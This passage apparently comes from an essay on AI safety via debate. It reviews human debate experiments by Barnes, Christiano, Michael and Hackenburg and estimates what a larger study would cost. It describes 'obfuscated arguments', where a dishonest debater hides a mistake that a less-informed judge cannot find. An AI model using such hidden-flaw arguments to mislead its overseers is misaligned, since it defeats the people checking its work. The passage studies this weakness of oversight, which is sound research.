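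Researchers have carried out parts of this plan. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described trials at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a hidden mistake, and the honest debater could be confident that the argument was wrong but unable to find the mistake. The researchers called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

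Michael and colleagues later ran the most careful version, but their experts' only advantage over the judge was having read a story. The judge could have caught up in half an hour, which is too little time to learn enough physics or finance to check a professional.

Hackenburg's study comes closer to Christiano's incentives, since it paid skilled people according to how well they persuaded and let some of them practise against their strongest competitor, but it didn't use questions with right answers. Nobody seems to have run a large experiment that combines professional experts, rewards for persuasion alone, repeated practice on similar judges and questions with known answers.

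Cost is probably one reason. Researchers would need about 250 sessions with one expert and 250 with two, or 750 expert appearances, to have a good chance of detecting an advantage for debate as large as the one Michael and colleagues found. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, the experts' fees would be about £210,000 if sessions lasted two hours and £840,000 if they lasted eight.
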